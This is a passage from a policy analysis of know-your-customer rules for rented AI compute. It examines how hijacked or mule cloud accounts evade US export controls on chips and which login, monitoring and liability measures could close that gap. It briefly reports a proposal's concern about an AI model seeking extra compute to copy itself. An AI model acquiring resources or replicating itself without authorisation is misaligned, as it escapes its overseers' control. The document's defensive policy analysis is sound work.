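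Two of the paper's footnotes come closer to the problem. One suggests that officials could search criminal marketplaces for covert resale of large amounts of AI compute, which might lead them to both stolen and mule accounts. The other considers an AI model that tries to get more compute, perhaps to copy itself, and recommends checking that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. Such a check would make it harder for an AI system to open an account, but it wouldn't stop one from taking over an existing account whose owner had already passed.

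The same researchers, Heim and Egan, went a little further in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a response to a US government consultation. They argued that governments can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones, because a provider can cut off a tenant at any time but a seller cannot recall a chip. In a table comparing the two, they wrote that a KYC scheme could include "continuous verification of users' identity and credentials", but they did not explain how this would work. Repeatedly verifying credentials would not expose a thief, because stolen credentials are genuine. Verifying the identity of the people using the account might, but KYC records usually don't name them.

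The omission matters less at the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Heim and Egan supported. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost at least $350 million on rented H100s and need more than 10,000 connected chips. Customers who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate a contract with the provider's staff, who would therefore have met the buyer, and a stranger with a stolen key could not easily do that.

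But Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures on smaller jobs every six months, broken down by region. If use by Chinese companies rose sharply, officials would have an early warning that some were splitting up large projects or moving small ones abroad to free their own chips for training. Hijacked accounts would distort these figures, because a Chinese company's jobs run through a German manufacturer's account would count as German.

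*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules. It distinguishes the customer from the person using the account, defining identity verification as checking that "a customer and/or user" is who they claim to be. But its discussion of how to verify identity covers only customers and their owners.

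According to the paper, customers can fake much of the information that identifies them, such as names, addresses and device details, but can hardly alter the billing records of which machines they rented and for how long. A provider therefore has better evidence of how much compute an account used than of who used it.

Heim and colleagues left the main protection against hijacking to the customer. The provider secures the buildings, hardware and network, while the customer decides who may log in and what each user may do. They thought good practice by both would stop most opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced ones, such as state-backed hacking groups. They therefore suggested stricter security standards for providers whose machines can train frontier models, to protect the models and data from theft. The same standards could also protect the computing power itself, though Heim and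 colleagues did not make that argument.

They also expected providers' records to help investigators link an incident to a real person or company. If the account had been hijacked, the records would identify the victim of the hijacking.

### The US customer-identification proposal of 2024

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US IaaS providers verify their foreign customers, to combat cyberattacks launched from rented US servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed rules for both requirements in January 2024. According to Heim and colleagues, the rules would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little it rented. The rules would also have let the government order providers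 to restrict accounts linked to a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

The proposal covered only foreign customers, so a foreign intruder could have avoided it by hijacking an American company's account. The provider would have had no duty to verify that company. If the intruder had trained a large model, the customer would have appeared to be domestic, and the provider would have had no reason to report the training as foreign.

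Under the 2021 order, providers were to keep verifying after sign-up that an account still belonged to a foreign customer, partly by recording the network addresses used to access it, with dates and times. This is closer to checking whether the customer still controls the account than anything in the researchers' proposals. But network addresses are weak evidence because intruders can hide theirs, as the one in Sysdig's case did with VPNs.

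The order also let the department exempt providers from identity checks if they followed good security practices for deterring abuse. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to reduce cyberattacks from rented servers, whoever launches them. It makes less sense for export control, where the government wants to know which companies are using the chips, because a secure account can still belong to a barred company.

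The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the US president, criticised broad identity checks in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, it objected that the checks would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make US providers less competitive. Some members' companies would have had to pay for the checks, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the committee's doubts about effectiveness are reasonable for attackers who use stolen accounts, since those attackers never go through sign-up.

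The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the separate 2021 order.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Export rules that are in force also rely on KYC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, allows the bureau to review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. One condition, according to the rule's introduction, is that the recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent "unauthorized remote access".

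Security engineers normally use "unauthorised access" to mean access without the account holder's permission. In the rule it seems to mean access by someone the US government has barred, such as a Chinese military body, because the introduction gives prohibited parties as its example. A barred party that hijacks an account meets both definitions. One that opens an account under its own name meets only the rule's definition, and an ordinary criminal who steals an account meets only the engineers'. KYC procedures are well suited to finding a barred party that applies openly, but poorly suited to finding one that has taken over someone else's account.

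The word "rigorous" appears only in the introduction. The binding part of the rule lists what an exporter must certify, including several items about access or security.

| What the exporter must provide | Would it cover an intruder in a customer's account? |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that no barred party "will be granted remote access" | Probably not, because nobody grants an intruder access |
| A description of the recipient's KYC procedures | Only if the recipient chooses to include checks on who is logging in |
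| A list of intended remote users from China and seven other places | No, because an intruder is not an intended user |
| Confirmation that the recipient and its cloud customers will not pass trained models to undisclosed users or give barred parties remote access to them | Probably not, because the promise concerns what they do themselves |
| A description of the recipient's physical security | No, because an intruder logs in from outside |

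None of these items mentions passwords, second factors, access keys or what the recipient should do after a break-in. The only item with "security" in its title covers physical security, which can help prevent someone from carrying chips out of the building. The list of remote users is more demanding, since a Chinese cloud company would have to name its Chinese customers. But a listed customer might have hundreds of employees and programs with their own credentials, and the exporter doesn't have to name those.

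The rule does let officials ask for more. Its introduction requires the receiving facility to "manage and limit" cloud services to prevent unauthorised access, and a reviewer could read this as covering login security. The bureau can choose how to check that certifications are accurate. Because it decides each case separately, it could also refuse an application from a data center with poor account protection, though the published text doesn't show whether it does.

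An earlier US rule placed more emphasis on security. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set baseline security obligations for data centers seeking to become "validated end users", a status the bureau grants to trusted recipients of controlled goods. The obligations were due to begin on 15 January 2026, the day the H200 rule took effect. But the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

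### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 greatly narrows this exception. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" with data centers in third countries.

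The rule still works by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer them if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 95 eight-H100 machines) to or for certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because the rule covers exports and chips already abroad, it does not appear to reach a hijacked account on machines that a provider bought and runs inside the United States.

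The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule includes several provisions against evasion. It covers indirect as well as direct access, so a data center can't avoid it by dealing with a Chinese company through a reseller it knows about. The headquarters test covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent. Data centers and exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them. All of these checks examine the customer, so an intruder using a hijacked account gives the data center no new company to investigate, and the real customer's ownership records would pass review.

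Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter's compliance depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction, so an exporter that sells chips to an honest data center does not violate the rule if someone breaks in a year later. But the rule also covers later changes in use, so a data center that starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence even if it had no such customers when it bought the chips.

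### What counts as knowledge

US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others. A data center operator therefore can't protect itself by refusing to read its security alerts. But the bureau's general guidance lets exporters rely on what customers tell them unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires more.

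Suppose a data center in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Danish drug company, and an engineer at a Chinese technology company uses a stolen administrator's password to run jobs on 800 of them at night. Those 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, just above the threshold. The data center has checked the Danish company thoroughly and believes the jobs are that company's, so it has no knowledge that it is supplying a Chinese company.

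A week later, the data center notices logins from an unfamiliar network, and the Danish company says they are not from its staff. The data center knows it has an intruder, but not where the intruder's employer is headquartered. An address in China would be a clue, though an intruder from elsewhere could rent a server there, and a Chinese intruder could use one in Denmark. The data center would probably shut the intruder out at once for ordinary security reasons. It would clearly have the knowledge that the rule requires only if it left the access open after learning who was behind it, or ignored strong evidence of this.

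Even then, lawyers could dispute whether a data center "provides" computing power to someone who steals it, because the word usually describes a service that a company means to supply. A broad reading would give data centers a strong reason to guard against hijacking, but would also make them responsible for crimes against their own customers. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so providers can still ask it to settle the question.

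The rule doesn't cover jobs below the threshold, even when everyone involved knows the facts. It doesn't stop a Chinese company from openly renting 20 H100s from the Norwegian data center, so it gives the company little reason to steal them.

### Who breaks the rules

Under January's rule, the equivalent of the Norwegian data center would be a Chinese cloud company that has received H200s under a US licence. A barred military institute might hijack an account belonging to one of the company's approved customers. The table shows who would probably be in breach in each case, assuming that only the intruder knew what was happening.

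| Party | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | No breach if its certifications were accurate | No breach without knowledge at the time of the sale |
| Data center | No breach if it followed its declared procedures | No breach until it knows whom it is supplying |
| Holder of the hijacked account | No apparent breach | No apparent breach |
| Intruder | Probably evasion, as well as a hacking offence | Probably evasion, as well as a hacking offence |

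The intruder breaks the law in both cases. Most countries prohibit entering a computer system without permission, and US export regulations forbid acting with intent to evade them. But to punish the intruder, officials would have to identify and reach someone whose name isn't in the provider's records and who may be in a country that won't cooperate. A barred party could therefore use restricted chips even though every company the rules were meant to supervise had complied.

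The holder of a mule account knows that someone else is using it. If the Danish company had sold access to the Chinese one, it could face penalties for helping the Chinese company evade the rule. The data center would still not be liable if its due diligence had turned up nothing suspicious. The risk of penalties gives a mule a reason to claim that its account was hacked. The claim would be hard to disprove if the mule had sold an access key, because the log would look the same whether the key was sold or stolen.

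A company that can't be penalised for being the victim of a theft has no regulatory reason to prevent it, though exempting victims may seem fair. The account holder has a financial reason, since it normally gets the bill, but the provider may be paid no matter who runs the job. Regulators could require specific precautions and penalise companies that neglect them, whether or not anyone can show what the company knew about the intruder. European data-protection law already lets regulators fine a company whose poor security let a thief take personal data, even if nobody ever identifies the thief.

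US sanctions law goes further than the export rules. The Treasury Department can impose civil penalties on a company for dealing with a sanctioned party even if the company didn't know and had no reason to know. In principle, it could penalise a provider if a sanctioned group used a hijacked account, although the provider could argue that it never dealt with the group. The Treasury also considers how seriously a company tried to comply, which gives providers some incentive to take precautions.

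### What banks must do after an account opens

KYC is one of several safeguards in banking. Egan and Heim list six duties of US financial institutions: to identify customers, establish who owns them, assess their risks, look more closely at the riskier ones, monitor accounts continuously and report suspicious activity to the government. Banks rely on login security and monitoring to stop thieves who have a customer's password, and must report many of the cases they find.

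The standard US form for reporting suspicious activity has a category for account takeover, so a bank can report that a criminal used a customer's account without accusing the customer. The bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the activity. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, whose analysts can look for links between cases at different banks, such as the same device or destination for the money.

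The compute proposals adopted only part of this system. Egan and Heim's scheme includes monitoring and reports to the government, but the reports concern customers who match a high-risk profile, such as a company on an export blacklist. A university whose key has been stolen doesn't match that profile. The January 2026 certifications don't require a recipient to report hijackings either. If thieves used the same methods to start GPU machines at five providers, each provider might treat its own case as an ordinary customer complaint. Reports of account takeovers would give officials information they can't get from usage totals.

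US banks also lose money when thieves take over accounts. Consumers who report a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft usually lose no more than $50, and the bank covers the rest. Businesses have less protection, but a bank generally has to show that it used reasonable security procedures before it can leave them with the loss. Under AWS's customer agreement, the account holder normally bears the loss.

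Legal duties alone did not change banks' behaviour. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A requirement to report hijacked compute accounts might be similarly slow to take effect, especially among small providers that would have to admit they had been breached.

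The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022. Compute providers would spend far less if the duties covered only the few customers who train frontier models, but hijacking is most likely to be noticed at that scale. Monitoring every customer with a few GPUs would cover many more of the accounts that thieves can use, but would cost correspondingly more.

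### The case for KYC despite the gap

The alternative to imperfect screening is to let restricted companies rent compute in their own names, which is roughly what the export rules allowed until November 2026. A restricted company could sign a contract for thousands of connected chips, reserve them for months and call the provider's engineers when something broke. With KYC and a rule against serving it, that company has to find a mule, hide behind a shell company or break into accounts, all of which are slower and riskier than signing a contract.

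A hijacked account is an especially poor substitute for a contract, because the intruder may lose it at any time. Staff who would rent chips through a loophole may refuse to take part in a break-in, and a company with foreign customers or investors could lose a good deal if exposed. These deterrents are weaker for intelligence agencies and criminal groups, which routinely break into computers. They may also be weak for some businesses, if Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese AI companies are true.

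KYC could also push some people from renting compute to stealing it. A barred company that would have paid for GPUs might respond to the new check by buying stolen credentials, which would harm an innocent account holder and make the provider's records less accurate. The policy's effect on the total compute that barred users get depends on how many of them switch and how much they can steal. It would probably still reduce the compute they get for large training runs, since few could replace thousands of rented chips with stolen ones, but a reduction is much less certain for small jobs.

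Another argument for KYC is that it helps even after a theft. Officials worried about a job on rented chips can use verified customer records to reach a real organisation, which can examine its own machines, say which jobs it started, preserve its logs and help trace how the key leaked. Without those records, they might find only an email address, which could belong to the intruder. In the university lab example, a phone call to the university could establish within a day that nobody there had started the weekend job. The caller would need to use contact details from the original identity check, because an intruder with enough permissions could have changed the ones in the account's settings.

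## Checks after sign-up and how far they close the gap

The phone call to the university would come after the stranger had finished the job. To stop an intruder sooner, a provider needs evidence about the operator while the account is in use. This evidence can come from the login and from changes in what the account does. Cloud companies already sell or require many of the relevant measures, but introduced them to reduce theft and fraud. The measures therefore work best when the account holder wants the intruder gone.

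### Logins that a fake page cannot capture

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If that proof is a code, an attacker can collect it through a fake login page and enter it on the real site seconds later. Passkeys and hardware security keys resist this attack because the user's device signs a fresh challenge from the website, and the signature works only for that website's address. Google Cloud recommends these methods and stricter help-desk rules, such as requiring a video call or a manager's approval before anyone resets a login.

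According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), MFA can block over 99 percent of identity-based attacks. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* notes that more than 97 percent of those attacks are password guessing, so the 99 percent figure offers less reassurance about the other kinds. If MFA stopped all the guessing and only two-thirds of the other attacks, it would still block 99 percent. The intruders in Sysdig's case and in the April 2026 case used keys and tokens that someone had left exposed, rather than guessing passwords.

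The three largest cloud companies now require MFA for some users. The table is based on announcements and guides from AWS (2025), Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Provider | Who must use MFA | Who need not |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Root users (the owner's login, with full control), on all types of account since June 2025 | Other users and access keys, which this requirement does not cover |
| Microsoft Azure | People who create, change or delete resources, through the website from October 2024 and through other tools from October 2025 | Software identities; customers could also postpone the second stage until July 2026 |
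| Google Cloud | Personal accounts from May 2025; most company accounts with a Google password from October 2026 | Users of single sign-on; organisations that opt out |

Google accepts codes sent by text message, and Microsoft treats phishing-resistant login as an optional, stricter setting. People with single sign-on log in through their employer's system. Google Cloud had planned to extend its MFA rule to them by the end of 2025 but now gives no date. Many large companies use single sign-on, so the rule may reach some of the biggest renters of GPUs last, although those companies may already require MFA.

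### Keys that expire and sessions that stay on one machine

MFA does not help once a thief has copied a live session. One response is to make credentials expire sooner. AWS recommends temporary credentials for programs. Okta recommends a similar arrangement for AI services, in which a program sends requests with a short-lived token. The program gets new tokens with a refresh token, which it keeps in the computer's protected password store.

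Okta's collection of infostealer data shows the limits of relying on tokens to expire. Most tokens of one common type lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but malware can also steal the refresh tokens used to get new ones. Many other sessions last much longer. Of the 9,829 Google login tokens in the collection, 9,213 had not expired when the data appeared online.

An hour can also be long enough to finish a fine-tuning job. The job that would take eight A100s two hours would take eight H100s about 38 minutes. A rented machine generally keeps running after the credential that started it expires, so the thief may need the credential only to start the machine.

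Device binding keeps a copied session from working for long on another computer. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains Google's version, which works in the Chrome browser. When a user logs in, a security chip in the computer creates a pair of keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key cannot leave the chip. The website then issues short-lived session cookies, the small files that show a user has logged in. Before issuing a new one, it requires the browser to prove that it has the private key. A thief can still copy a cookie, but it soon expires and the thief's computer cannot get another.

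The feature reached Windows users in April 2026, and the next month Google turned it on by default for business customers using Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure. Each website has to add support on its own servers, which is why Okta says the technology is still at an early stage. Google is still working on protection for single sign-on and exploring support for computers without a security chip.

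Device binding shows that the session is still on the same computer, but not who is operating it. Malware still on an engineer's laptop might send requests through the laptop's own browser. To protect privacy, the design also uses a different key for each session and hides the device's identity from websites, so a cloud provider could not use it to find out that several customers' accounts were being run from one laptop.

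This doesn't protect access keys, because programs that use them don't rely on browser cookies. Okta recommends a comparable method for programs that requires them to prove they hold a private key whenever they use a token. But an unattended program must be able to access that key without human help, and if the key is stored in an ordinary file, malware can copy it along with the token.

### Blocking keys that have leaked

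Providers can also search for leaked keys before thieves use them. AWS monitors public code repositories and other sources for customers' keys. When it finds one, it automatically restricts the key, opens a support case and alerts the customer. Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* describes a test of this system with a key posted on GitHub. AWS restricted the key after 67 seconds. Someone tried to use it 13 seconds later, and AWS's warning email arrived 36 seconds after that. In this test, the email alone would have come too late for the owner to block the first attempt.

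AWS blocks certain actions that could create resources or expose data, but it leaves the key active because switching it off might stop the customer's own systems. The customer has to delete the key. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, points out that the restrictions cover only a limited set of actions, although AWS had recently added more in response to real attacks. Some customers also automate their own response. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM Exposed Credential Detection and Response* describes a system that responds to AWS's alerts before staff have to act.

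This approach depends on the provider finding the key. AWS warns that its scanning tools miss keys stored outside the places they search, and a key that an infostealer copies from a laptop may never appear in public. Scanners also cannot find a key that a mule sells privately. Even among the publicly exposed keys that Truffle Security found still working, AWS had restricted only a small share.

### A fresh check before a large launch

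Step-up authentication demands new, stronger proof of identity before a risky action. Azure's MFA rule comes close to this. According to Microsoft, a user who logged in without MFA can view existing resources but gets an error when trying to create one, and some programs then prompt the user for a second factor. But the rule applies equally to creating a small website and a large GPU machine. It also requires only that the session include MFA, so a thief who copied the session after the victim completed MFA would probably pass.

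One check against hijacked GPUs is to require approval again at launch. If the university lab's provider had required it for any machine with eight or more GPUs, it would have sent a request to the lab director's phone that Friday night, showing the type of machine, its location and the user name "train-pipeline". The stranger had the key but couldn't have approved the request without the phone. The director wasn't expecting the job and could have stopped the machine from starting by refusing. The details in the request would make the director less likely to approve it without thinking.

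The lab's own program may also need to start machines at night, when nobody is there to approve them. Azure's MFA rule exempts software identities. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes how attackers used hijacked software identities to explore Azure accounts, delete resources and get more credentials. One intrusion lasted 18 hours, and the attackers deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). Attackers who hijacked a software identity with permission to start GPU machines could start them without triggering the MFA check.

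Customers could approve such programs in advance. The lab's director might allow "train-pipeline" to use up to eight GPUs on weekdays and require a person's approval for anything more. A thief could then use the key only within that allowance. Spending caps work similarly, and Okta notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies let customers set them on individual keys. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to give each AI agent its own identity and a named human sponsor. The sponsor could also answer questions about an unexpected job.

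These checks don't stop a mule, who will approve the buyer's job. But a mule who approved every large launch on their own phone can't easily claim later that a thief was using the account. Fresh checks could therefore deter some mules and help officials penalise others.

### What the provider sees and what the customer knows

A provider can also look for sudden changes in an account's behaviour. AWS, for example, has a check for irregular machine use that might come from a stolen key. But each sign of a hijacking can have an innocent explanation, and usually only the customer knows whether it applies.

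| What the provider sees | What the customer can judge |
|---|---|
| GPU machines in a new region | Whether a team has moved its work there |
| The account's first request for H100s | Whether a new project needs them |
| Spending at ten times the usual rate | Whether anyone approved the budget |
| Requests from an unfamiliar network | Whether an employee is travelling or a supplier has changed |

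Providers may also have more technical evidence. Six providers told Heim and colleagues they often collect data on how hard chips are working and how machines communicate, which helps them run their services efficiently. Researchers have used such data to train classifiers that distinguish AI jobs across ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers' jobs would be more varied than those in the studies, most of which the researchers ran themselves. An operator could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

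Even a perfect classifier couldn't identify who started a job, because a training job looks much the same whether the customer or an intruder runs it. Classification helps mainly when the job doesn't fit the customer, for example when an account that has only run already trained models starts training one.

Thieves can hide some of the signs. Okta describes browsers built for using stolen sessions, which let a thief choose where the traffic appears to come from. This defeats alarms triggered when a user seems to have travelled impossibly far between logins. A customer can accept requests only from approved network addresses, though this is inconvenient for staff who travel. Mule accounts may show no change, because a mule who opens an account for a buyer can rent GPUs from the first day.

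### How long detection takes

AWS restricted Xebia's key within 67 seconds because it recognised the key and did not have to judge anyone's behaviour. Finding an intruder usually takes much longer when nobody knows the key has been stolen. METR took three weeks, and the median in Mandiant's investigations, which covered intrusions of every kind, was 14 days. The victims in those investigations detected 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, heard about 34 percent from outsiders, and learned of the other 14 percent from the attackers, as often happens with ransomware. Someone quietly using GPUs has no reason to tell the victim, so such hijackings may take longer to discover.

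In 14 days, eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP and cost between $7,400 and $9,500 at the October prices. If the provider found the intruder after one day, both figures would be a fourteenth as large. An alarm after an hour would still come too late to prevent the 38-minute fine-tuning job, and only a check before launch can reliably stop jobs that short.

### Why most alerts can be false

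Large providers already handle an enormous number of warnings. Microsoft (2026) analyses about 31 million identity-risk detections on an average day. Because hijacked accounts are rare, even an accurate detector may flag far more honest customers than intruders. The share of alerts that are right is:

Correct share = hijacked accounts caught ÷ (hijacked accounts caught + honest accounts flagged)

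Suppose that a provider has a million accounts and intruders have hijacked 100 of them. Its detector catches 95 percent of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest ones. Suppose also that 2,000 accounts, including 10 of the hijacked ones, start large GPU jobs. All of these numbers are illustrative assumptions.

| | All accounts | Accounts starting large GPU jobs |
|---|---|---|
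| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Hijacked | 100 | 10 |
| Hijacked accounts caught, on average | 95 | 9.5 |
| Honest accounts flagged | About 5,000 | About 10 |
| Alerts that are right | About 2% | About half |

The detector is as accurate for accounts running large GPU jobs as it is for the whole customer base. Its alerts are more reliable for the GPU accounts because one in 200 of them is hijacked, compared with one in 10,000 overall. If staff spent half an hour on each alert, they would need about 2,500 hours for the whole customer base and about 10 for the large GPU jobs.

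A provider can therefore check much more carefully if only large jobs trigger the check. It could telephone 20 customers, but not 5,000 every time it ran the detector. For the larger group, it would need a method that takes less staff time, such as an automatic message asking customers to confirm the activity.

However, the size trigger misses the other 90 hijacked accounts, where intruders are running smaller jobs. This matters little to a regulator concerned with frontier training, but a lot to one concerned with fine-tuning or cyberattacks. Intruders who knew the trigger size could also stay just below it or spread independent jobs over several accounts.

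The detector might also perform worse on large AI customers, whose legitimate use can change abruptly. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and only 9 percent of its alerts would be correct. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high for classifying jobs if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. A false alarm would do less harm if it led only to a phone call.

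### What KYC for AI could require

Regulators could make some of these measures a condition of renting large amounts of compute. Researchers have proposed parts of such a system. The other options below are inferences from those proposals and from security and banking practice.

| Requirement | What others have proposed | What is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account security | Heim and colleagues: strong security standards for frontier AI developers and for the providers that serve them | Specific login rules for every large compute customer |
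| Repeated checks at compute thresholds | Egan and Heim: KYC before a customer crosses a threshold, and monitoring afterwards | Checking who is operating the account at each threshold |
| Retained access logs | Heim and colleagues: laws that require providers to keep relevant records | A minimum period for keeping records of logins and GPU launches |
| Reports of hijacked GPU use | Egan and Heim: reports to the government about high-risk customers | A duty to report customers' accounts that intruders have hijacked |

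A minimum security standard could require phishing-resistant login for anyone who can launch more than a set number of GPUs, expiring credentials for software, and a second person's approval for higher quotas. The provider could check most of this from the account's settings without looking at the customer's work, so customers would lose little privacy. The standard would burden customers with older systems most, because they would have to rewrite software that relies on permanent keys. Microsoft let customers with complex systems postpone part of its MFA rule by nine months, and Google lets some organisations opt out altogether. Similar exemptions in a KYC rule could exclude the customers with the weakest security.

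Heim and colleagues describe a process that a provider could adapt for repeated checks. The provider lists the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model and verifies the identity of any customer who wants or already uses one. It asks the customer what the machines are for, compares the answer with its technical records, and investigates any mismatch. An intruder's job might not match the customer's answer, which would give the provider a reason to call the customer. If the job did match, the provider would also need the kind of approval described in the university example.

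Approvals could disrupt large training runs, which often stop after a fault and restart automatically. If a run on 1,000 H100s stopped on a Saturday night and waited eight hours for someone to approve the restart, the customer would waste $22,000 to $28,000 in rent at the October prices. The customer could avoid this by approving the whole run in advance. But an intruder in the account could then use the approved machines, and the provider would have to rely on the customer's staff to notice.

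Access logs are useful only if they still exist when investigators need them. Mandiant found that intruders using one stealthy type of malware stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in. For KYC, the provider could keep a short record of each GPU launch that lists the credential, network address, machines and any approval. The record would not need to include the customer's code, data or prompts.

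Even so, a year of these records would reveal when and where individual employees worked, and thieves might steal them. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could see summary figures on request, while providers keep the details confidential unless officials need them for enforcement or a court case. They also warn that privacy laws differ between countries, which would make a common standard harder to agree on.

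A duty to report hijackings should apply only after the provider or customer has confirmed them. In the million-account example, a provider that reported every alert would wrongly name more than 50 customers for each one whose account had been hijacked. The provider could leave out the victim's name at first. The duty might also discourage detection, since a provider that never looks for intruders has nothing to report. Regulators would have to combine the duty with a minimum standard of monitoring, which would cost small providers more in proportion to their revenue.

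### Who pays for hijacked use

Providers' willingness to adopt these measures depends partly on who bears the loss. Under the AWS customer agreement, the account holder normally bears it, although AWS may choose to forgive a bill.

Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* makes a limited exception. If Google's paid security service fails to detect cryptocurrency mining on a customer's virtual machines and warn the customer, Google will credit the cost, up to $1 million in any 12 months. The customer must have followed Google's recommended security practices and must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack. Peacock, a Google product manager who announced the programme, warned that a single attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days.

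The programme gives Google a financial reason to catch miners quickly, but its terms refer only to mining. If an intruder trained a model on the same machines, the customer could face the same bill with no right to the credit. The 30-day limit also makes the programme less useful to customers who check their spending only when the monthly bill arrives.

Regulators could extend the idea by making the provider pay for any large GPU job that it started without the required approval. The customer would still pay if it had approved the job or switched off a protection. In the university example, if the GPUs were H100s, the provider would lose $1,300 to $1,700 at the October prices for the stranger's weekend of use. One such loss is small, but many would give a provider a good reason to improve its checks.

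Some account holders would abuse this rule by running expensive jobs and then blaming an intruder. Approval records would expose many of these false claims, but not those of a customer who had deliberately let someone else use the approving phone. Small GPU companies might also be unable to absorb a loss of $1 million. They could reduce the risk by keeping each customer's GPU quota low until the customer turned on launch approvals. This would not affect customers who never rent GPUs.
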